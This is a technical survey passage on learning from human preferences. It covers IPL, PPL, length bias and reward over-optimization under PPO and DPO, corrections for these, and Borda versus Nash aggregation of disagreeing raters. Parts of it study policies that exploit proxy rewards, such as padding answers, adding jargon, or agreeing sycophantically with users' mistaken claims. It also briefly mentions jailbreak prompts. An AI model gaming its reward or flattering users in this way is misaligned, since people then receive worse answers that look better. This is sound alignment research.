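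IPL inserts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the Q-function until they fit the labels, while IQL's usual updates improve the estimate of $V$. IPL also penalizes large implied rewards, because the undetermined constant could otherwise make the values grow without limit. When Hejna and Sadigh removed this penalty, the score on the Hopper replay data fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

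The IPL paper compared IPL with the paper's own two-step version on eight datasets with human labels, four from locomotion and four from robot arms. Both used IQL and the same data augmentation. The two-step version averaged 83.7 and IPL 79.2, while IQL with the true reward averaged 81.5. Most of IPL's deficit comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-expert, where it scored 74.5 against 103.0. On six of the other seven, the two methods were within about 4 points of each other. IPL's results varied less across training runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2.

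An earlier implementation of the two-step method, with the same general kind of reward network, averaged 67.6. Hejna and Sadigh's version averaged 16 points higher, which they attribute to careful tuning and data augmentation. That gain is several times the effect of removing the reward network.

With scripted labels on five MetaWorld tasks, they also varied the number of labels. The table gives average success rates.

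| Labels | Learned reward with IQL | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 49% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 55% |
| 4,000 | 60% | 63% |

IPL trails the two-step method slightly at 500 labels, where its lead should be largest if fitting a separate reward wasted scarce labels. Much of its 9-point lead at 2,000 labels comes from one task, sliding a plate, on which the two-step method's success fell from 57% with 1,000 labels to 24% with 2,000. IPL had no such drop, but its implied reward keeps changing while the policy learns, which Hejna and Sadigh blame for unstable training on some datasets.

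### Which policy produced the segment

CPL's definition of regret leaves out something about the agent in the clip. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, point out that the optimal advantage scores each action as though the agent would behave perfectly from then on. They define regret by what the agent's actual policy $\pi$ goes on to achieve:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

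In the earlier example, the agent is 5 steps from the goal. If it takes one step right and then needs 8 more steps instead of 4, the step right still has an optimal advantage of 0, so CPL treats it as perfect. Under the new definition, $Q^\pi$ is −9 and the regret is 4.

The distinction matters most when a dataset mixes clips from good and bad policies. Clips from a weak policy may suggest that one state is the better place to be, while clips from a strong policy suggest another. A learner that assumes every clip came from the optimal policy has to explain the conflict as chance in the environment, and draws the wrong conclusion about which actions are good. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch. Their method (PPL) attaches to each segment a label that identifies the policy behind it. Its score for a step is

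$$\alpha\big[\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \bar D\big],$$

where $\bar D$ measures how far the agent's later behaviour is expected to depart from the optimal policy. Training therefore raises the probability of the actions in chosen segments, as CPL does, and also accounts for the quality of the policy that produced them. Cho and colleagues report significant improvements in offline MetaWorld tests, on datasets from one policy and from several.

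The extra label adds information that may be missing from both the preference and the recorded actions, so any gain from it does not show that a reward model had discarded something. It is also unclear whether the new definition describes how people choose. A rater who watches a two-second clip cannot see how the agent behaves afterwards, and may judge the clip by what a competent agent could still do from where it ends, which is closer to CPL's assumption. When outcomes depend on luck, the rater may judge the outcome rather than the decision. Knox and colleagues suspected in 2022 that people can judge either one, depending on their training and on how the question is presented in the interface. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* explores that possibility, which would let developers choose a preference model first and then teach raters to follow it.

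## Length bias and over-optimization in language models

A reward model can use the right formula for human choice and still learn something the developer didn't want, because raters' labels reflect their habits. For example, people who compare chatbot answers often slightly prefer longer ones. A reward model fitted to their labels gives long answers higher scores, and policy training can then turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour.

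### How a small bias grows

Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, but raters choose the longer one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.2. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the error of 0.2 therefore multiplies the odds of the longer answer by

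$$e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2 \approx 7.4.$$

If the reference policy produced the two answers equally often, the trained policy produces the longer one 88% of the time, even though the raters were nearly indifferent. At $\beta = 0.05$ the figure is 98%.

The formula also amplifies real differences in quality. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the odds of an answer that deserves one extra point by about 22,000, so a length bonus of 0.2 won't make up for a difference that large. The bonus matters among answers of similar quality, where it outweighs a true difference of 0.1.

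The same arithmetic applies to sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's view even when it is wrong. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's mistaken claim 20% of the time and corrects it the other 80%. If raters share the mistake often enough to choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, training at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the agreement rate to 65%.

For any trait $A$ that an answer may have, the optimal policy's probability of producing it changes as $\beta$ falls at the rate

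$$\frac{dP(A)}{d(1/\beta)} = P(A)\,\big[1 - P(A)\big]\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{not } A]\Big),$$

where the averages are over the policy's current answers. A trait spreads whenever the answers that have it score higher on average, whether or not it is the reason for the higher scores. If flattering answers also happen to be better informed, flattery will spread along with the information.

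### Length under PPO

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's improvement comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with machine-generated labels.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
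| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between learned reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, they sorted answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins. Few WebGPT or Stack answers from before and after training fell into the same bins, which makes those estimates less reliable. They therefore repeated the measurement with a stronger KL penalty, which reduced the growth in length on WebGPT. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%.

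The WebGPT labels favour length about as much as the raters in the 55% example do, yet PPO more than doubled the length of the answers. The reward model accounted for much of the amplification, turning a slight preference for length in the labels into a correlation of 0.72 between its scores and length. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training to find out why. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little about them. When it did predict a clear winner, rightly or wrongly, it usually picked the longer answer. Length is easy to learn, and it can dominate the scores when the other reasons for a rater's choice are hard to learn.

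Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while policies trained on the learned reward won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models that imitate human raters and may themselves favour length. That preference can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons, even though on WebGPT and RLCD those answers were longer than the length-only policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty rules out repetitive padding, so training for length produces more descriptive answers.

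### Length under DPO

DPO has no reward network, but it also makes answers longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on two sets of human labels. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue set (5% longer) and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summarization set (8% longer). Yet the trained models produced answers about twice as long on average as those in the data.

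Removing the reward network leaves this bias in place because DPO fits the same labels with the same logistic loss. If raters tended to choose the longer answer, raising the probability of longer answers lowers the loss, whether or not the raters cared about length.

DPO's loss may add its own length bias. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the same small change to each token changes the total more in a long answer. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 2.0 to a 200-token answer but only 0.5 to a 50-token one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) includes a proof that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length, and reports that a corrected version shortens answers by 10–40% while improving performance. An ordinary reward model doesn't have this problem because it produces one score for the finished answer. In this respect,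 leaving out the reward network could make length bias worse.

The bias is also easy to miss if a developer checks only the training data. When Park and colleagues calculated DPO's implicit reward on the labelled training pairs, it had little or no correlation with length. But on answers the trained policy generated, length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward.

### Measuring over-optimization

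Length is only one feature that a policy can exploit. To measure the total effect of such exploitation, researchers need a true score to compare with the learned one, but asking people to judge every version of a policy is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher score. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

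The labels in this experiment agree perfectly with the gold scores, so the errors come from the proxy rather than from inconsistent or biased raters. The proxy was trained on a limited number of labels and may be too small to reproduce the gold model.

Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold scores followed the curves

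$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$ and is back to zero at $d = 4$. The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out as the peak, so it declines more gently.

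Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies gave a smaller $b$, and therefore a later and higher peak. More labels also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

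Random errors in the proxy are not enough to make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, each extra point of proxy score adds an average of 0.75 points to the gold score. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. A fall requires either a different kind of noise or errors that get worse in the direction that training pushes the policy. Such worsening errors are likely when a policy moves away from the answers in the labelled data.

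### The same test without a reward network

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same curve in direct methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with other functions of the same difference in implicit reward. For each method, they tried seven values of $\beta$ to vary how far the model could move from the reference policy. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against those in the dataset.

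Performance rose and then fell with all three methods. When $\beta$ allowed a lot of movement, the models typically peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' PPO curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the PPO curve, so the exact formula matters less than the shape.

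The two studies show that over-optimization can occur without a separate reward network. They don't show which family over-optimizes more, because they used different models and tasks, and GPT-4's judgments are not on the same scale as a gold reward.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that no rater compared. As in the earlier example of three actions, a policy can take probability in equal proportion from both answers in a pair and give it to one that nobody compared, without changing the loss. To test whether training reaches such solutions in practice, they trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. With all three losses, the probability of both labelled sequences fell during training, and some sequences absent from the data became quite likely.

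In language models, a falling probability for the chosen answers isn't a reliable warning sign. The summarization models improved at first as those probabilities fell, and got worse only after they fell further.

### Newer models

These experiments used models that are now old and small. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The study varied the number of labels from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached with each proxy.

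They also proved a limit on how much a given number of labels can help. In their simplified setting, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are relevant to any one prompt. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit. More labels raise it very slowly. With $p = 1$ and no limit on $K$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$, so 500 times as many labels allow a gain 37% larger.

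The proof holds however the policy uses the labels, so the limit applies to direct methods as well as two-step ones. But the assumption of independent rewards is very restrictive, because it means that a label on one answer gives no information about similar answers.

In the experiments, the peak gold score did grow roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern held when random errors reversed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and trained no policies, so their results don't directly measure what PPO or DPO would do.

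Over-optimization also occurs when the reward comes from a rubric, which spells out the criteria for a good answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that on medical questions unlike those used in training, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

A recent legal-reasoning model also produced the longer, worse answers that Singhal and colleagues warned about. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a proxy reward made the model's answers 86 words longer and added citations and legal jargon, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Early in the run, accuracy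 on a smaller test set fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 while the proxy reward rose.

That run shows no initial improvement at the checkpoints measured, but other patterns are possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work that found four in best-of-$n$ and similar methods: steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. A proxy that scores every answer 5 points too high is inaccurate but ranks answers perfectly, so optimizing against it does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimization selects.

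### Where the bias comes from, and what corrects it

Bias can enter through the labels, through the pretrained network, or when the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the labelled data, and the correction depends on the source.

To test how much of the length bias came from the labels, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, so the imbalance in the labels seems to explain nearly all of the bias there. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy on held-out labels also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The machine-generated answers labeled as better may differ from the others in traits that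 correlate with length, such as detail, or the network may have linked length with helpfulness before it was trained on any labels.

A length penalty leaves the labels alone and changes the objective. Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha$ points per token from the reward and repeat the DPO derivation. The result is DPO's usual loss with one extra term:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

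where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If raters give an answer that is 20 tokens longer an undeserved 0.2 points, $\alpha = 0.01$ cancels the error exactly. When the chosen answer is longer, the extra term accounts for part of the rater's choice, so the policy's probabilities have to change less to fit it.

The penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate at the same $\beta$. Compared with ordinary DPO models that wrote answers of the same length, the penalized models won up to 20% more often on dialogue and 15% more often on summaries. In one dialogue run, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. The penalized model kept improving for two full passes through the data and ended with a higher win rate.

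A length penalty can correct length bias without preventing over-optimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added one to their 2.8-billion-parameter summarization model, output quality still rose and then fell, and this pattern may have become more severe. A length penalty is even harder to apply during PPO. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, it stopped the reward from improving at all on two of the three datasets.

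The pretrained network is a source of bias because developers rarely build a reward model from scratch. As Liu and colleagues describe, they usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number:

$$r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y).$$

Here $\phi$ is the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and $\eta$ is a list of weights. Liu and colleagues note that training on the labels usually adjusts the whole network. The network still starts with associations learned from its pretraining text. If no label compares answers about, for example, whether loyalty matters more than honesty, the reward model will still score such answers, and the scores will depend largely on what the network learned in pretraining. Collecting more labels on other subjects may not change those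 scores. A DPO-trained policy also starts from a pretrained network, so pretraining can influence it in the same way.

The 2024 summarization tests give some evidence that the starting network matters. With the same labels and loss, length explained far more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, so the difference must come from the networks. But Pythia models of different sizes learn from the same text, so the difference reflects their capacity. The result shows that a weaker network relies more on simple features, but it doesn't show that a network passes on particular values from its pretraining.

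Reward ensembles are meant to reduce errors in scoring unfamiliar answers. The developer trains several reward models on the same labels and distrusts scores on which they disagree. Suppose three models score one answer 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and another 2.8, 0.2 and 1.5. The second answer has the higher average, but a cautious developer who uses the lowest score will favour the first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends ensembles as a practical way to handle reward uncertainty. However, ensembles can't detect an error that every model shares. If the labels favour length, all three models will add roughly the same bonus to long answers, and the lowest score will include it. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and others that found ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

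Fresh labels on the policy's current answers address the shift more directly, because they replace guesses about unfamiliar answers with evidence. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests this with a strong "expert" model in place of human raters. New feedback brought the reward model back into line with the expert, but when the reward model learned only from numerical scores, the policy over-optimized it again within 200 training steps in every round. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was much less prone to over-optimization. In this case, reducing feedback to a number discarded information that would have made the reward harder to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimization, with smaller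 gains each time.

### Checking the reward model before using it

One practical advantage of an explicit reward model over DPO is that a developer can study and correct its scores before they affect any policy. Singhal and colleagues found the correlation of 0.72 by scoring eight answers from the same model to each prompt. With DPO, a developer has no reward to examine until the policy has been trained.

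In their experiments, correcting the reward model improved the policy on Stack but not on RLCD. On Stack, PPO with the length-balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for ordinary PPO, and the simulated raters preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, where balancing had barely reduced the correlation, PPO with the balanced reward model won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

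Another correction adds pairs made from different prompts. Each pair matches an answer that raters had rejected with a good answer to an unrelated prompt, and labels the rejected answer as better because it is on topic. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation with length, and the resulting policy wrote answers 40% shorter than ordinary PPO's while winning 49% of comparisons with it. On Stack, the policy won 58% of comparisons with almost no change in length, and on RLCD it won 44%. Both corrections work by changing the labels, so a developer could use the same data for DPO, but an explicit reward model lets the developer check whether the correction has worked before training the policy.

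Accuracy on held-out labels, the usual check on a reward model, is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy. The balanced Stack reward model matched 61.9% of held-out labels and the ordinary one matched 70%, yet the balanced one led to the better policy. The held-out labels also favour long answers, so a reward model that shares this bias scores higher on them. Rafailov and colleagues similarly found that the accuracy of the implicit reward in DPO was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy. Testing what the scores depend on is more useful, for example by comparing the scores of answers that differ in length but are similar in quality.

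Even a careful check for length bias before training covers only answers that the starting policy can produce. Park and colleagues found length bias in implicit rewards on the trained policy's own answers, but almost none on the labelled pairs. An explicit reward model could fail in the same way, so a developer would have to repeat the check on new answers as the policy changes.

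## One reward score for raters who disagree

Many raters slightly prefer longer answers, which pushes their labels in the same direction. Raters can also want different things, but developers usually pool everyone's labels and fit a single reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat these differences as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context also includes the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed and any passing lapse of judgement.

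### The Borda count

They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here orders answers by their average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. As in the opening section's example, fitting the model makes each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A higher score raises an answer's predicted win rate against every other answer, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score.

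Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival in 60% of comparisons, but B wins the most comparisons overall because every rater prefers it to C. With B's score set to zero, the fitted scores are −0.31 for A and −1.55 for C, so the model predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time.

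If raters compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. No rater ranks C first, but if C is added and raters compare all three pairs equally often, B gets the highest score. A and B tie if raters compare A with B exactly twice as often as they compare each of the other two pairs, and A comes first if they compare A with B more often than that.

DPO with unrestricted probabilities minimizes the same loss, as in the opening section's example, so it gives the same score gaps and ranking. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, either method produces B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. At $\beta = 0.1$, B's share rises to 95.5%. If the raters had compared only A and B, A's share at $\beta = 0.1$ would have been 98.3%.

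### What the labels lack and what the score discards

A choice between two answers doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions, whose developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 point from the distraction, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Showing the information would gain 1.2 points on average, but 80% of comparisons would favour leaving it out. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, showing it would lose 0.4 points on average, but the labels would be the same.

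A comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without this information, no deterministic algorithm can always rank options by average utility (the average value to the raters), even with unlimited data. Their proof assumes that each rater always picks the option they value more. Ratings on a common scale would supply the missing information, because ordinary regression on ratings converges to the average. Comparisons are also enough when disagreement acts like random noise that is independent and identically distributed for every option.

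Fitting one score discards other information in the labels, because populations with equal win totals get equal scores. Suppose that in a second population, A beats B 40% of the time, and A and B each beat C 80% of the time. The win totals for A, B and C are again 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4, but now B wins both of its head-to-head contests, as A did in the first population.

Pooling also removes the raters' identities. In the first population, each rater has a firm favourite, so a chatbot personalised to each user could give everyone their first choice by showing A to 60% of them and B to the rest. A population of identical raters, each picking A over either rival 60% of the time and always picking B over C, would produce the same pairwise win rates but gain nothing from personalisation. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the types of rater in a population,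 and that rankings of at least three answers are needed.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and predicts a preference with

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

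where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 point apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the first answer should win 92% of the time. If both are 2, it should win only 64%. A second, "categorical" version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. The spread is meant to capture hidden context, so unlike the disagreement within a reward ensemble, it need not shrink as labels accumulate.

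They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a set of human labels from the AI company Anthropic. In one half of the data, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which criterion the rater used for each label. They then scored pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

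| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

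The cautious versions score an answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. This step accounts for the whole improvement, because without it both distributional models scored the harmful answer higher more often than the standard model did. The experiment didn't train a chatbot, so it shows only what the reward models would have encouraged.

Caution works here because raters with different aims disagreed most about the harmful answers, but it would also penalize any other disputed answer. In the Pell Grant example, the worst outcomes are the high-income students' small losses, so caution would give the developer another reason to hide the information.

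The spread also helps a developer detect hidden context. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each one. For the mean-and-spread model, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical model's share also fell, to 0.41 on the combined labels. But its share on harmlessness alone was 0.53, the same as the mean-and-spread model's on the combined labels, so a developer needs more than a single figure to tell whether a dataset mixes two aims.

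### Keeping the pairwise probabilities

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model takes a prompt and two answers, and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. For ten answers, it can store 45 separate win rates, while a reward model has only nine independent score gaps. The preference model can therefore represent cycles and record that A beats B even when B has the higher total.

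With no single score to maximize, they define the goal through a game. Two players each choose a policy, the policies each produce an answer, and a player's payoff is the probability of having the preferred answer. The method looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent. When both players use it, neither can gain by changing, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. It is also the von Neumann winner from the opening section. For the 60/40 raters, it always answers A.

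Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cycle of preferences. Three types of rater each care about a different pair of answers and are indifferent about the others, so overall each answer beats one rival two-thirds of the time and loses to the other just as often. If all three types are equally common, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. If one type is one percentage point rarer, the Nash probabilities move by at most one point, but a reward model now ranks one answer highest, and a policy that maximizes the reward gives only that answer. This comparison leaves out the KL penalty. The rewards of adjacent answers in the ranking differ by only about 0.01, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, the standard method would choose the three answers about 37%, 33% and 30% of the time.

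Their algorithm, Nash-MD, also penalizes movement from the reference policy. Each update starts by mixing the current policy with the reference:

$$\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)$ is the answer's win rate against the mixture. The update raises the probability of answers that tend to beat what the policy currently produces.

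The 60/40 raters show why this does not lead to the Borda winner. With no penalty and all three answers equally likely at the start, B wins 63% of the time against the current policy, A 57% and C 30%, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as 50%. The first update therefore favours B. But as C's probability keeps falling, B's perfect record against C counts for less. Once C's probability drops below 20%, A has a higher win rate than B and gains on it until the policy produces only A.

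Munos and colleagues prove that, when the algorithm can adjust each answer's probability separately, the KL divergence between the penalized game's equilibrium and the policy after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. At $\beta = 0.1$, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates. The guarantee applies to the latest policy. Many older game-solving methods only guarantee that the average of all past policies converges, and storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of space.

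In their language-model test, Munos and colleagues trained policies to summarize text and had another model, PaLM 2 Large, judge the summaries. The best Nash version beat a standard RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. Training against only the current policy gave 48.9%, and against only the starting model, 14.8%. The 59.8% came from the best of six mixing strengths, the worst of which won 28.4%, so the choice of opponent mattered more than the choice between the two approaches. The researchers say the test does not establish which approach is better, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. With a single judge, the test also cannot show whether the method serves disagreeing raters better.

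### Self-play

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aim for the same equilibrium and prove that one player is enough to find it. The game is symmetric, so two players who start with the same policy and follow the same rule will always make the same changes. Their method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), therefore trains one policy and rewards each trajectory by its win rate against others from that policy:

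$$r_t(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim \pi_t}\big[2P(\tau \succ \tau') - 1\big].$$

In practice, the software compares each new trajectory with 10 to 100 recent ones, divides the resulting reward equally among the trajectory's steps, and passes it to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward is still a scalar, but it changes whenever the policy does.

Developers can get a similar effect from a reward model by refitting it often. In the 60/40 case, once the policy has nearly stopped producing C, raters mostly compare A with B, so a refitted reward model would score A highest. Swamy and colleagues mention this possibility, and in their experiments they retrained the competing reward model continuously on new behaviour. Freezing it partway through training made its results consistently worse.

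The experiments used scripted raters that both methods could query at any time. With three options and cyclic preferences, SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium, while the policy trained with a reward model settled on a single option. When a hidden true reward determined the labels, SPO matched the reward model or learned faster. SPO lost that advantage when random label errors were added. It then did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, because its direct comparisons don't average out errors the way a fitted model does.

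In another test, a simulated robot had to collect as much reward as possible while staying under a limit in the last quarter of each run. SPO managed this consistently, while the reward model often failed. But the reward model was Markov, so one with memory might have done better.

SPO used no learned model in these tests because a script answered every query. With a fixed set of human labels, Swamy and colleagues would first fit a preference model, as Munos and colleagues do, but they did not test that case. SPO would then rely on an intermediate model, though that model would not have to reduce the win rates to one score per answer.

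Munos and colleagues note that IPO, a direct method related to DPO, also approximates the Nash equilibrium when it trains on fresh answers from the current policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this form of self-play, finds a possible source of instability, and tests an added stabilizing step on language models.

### Which winner is right

The case for A is that it would beat either rival in a direct vote, whether or not C is available. The Nash policy's choice is also harder to manipulate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain under Borda count by misreporting their preferences. Here, if the 60% who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win. The Nash policy picks A either way, so these raters gain nothing by lying.

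The case for B is that everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters rank A last. Whether B is the better answer depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0, and the minority values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. B is then worth 0.88 on average and A only 0.6. If the majority instead values B at 0.1, and the minority values C at 0.9 and A at 0.8, A is worth 0.92 and B 0.46. The rankings are the same in both cases, so each voting rule picks the same answer in both and can't be right both times.

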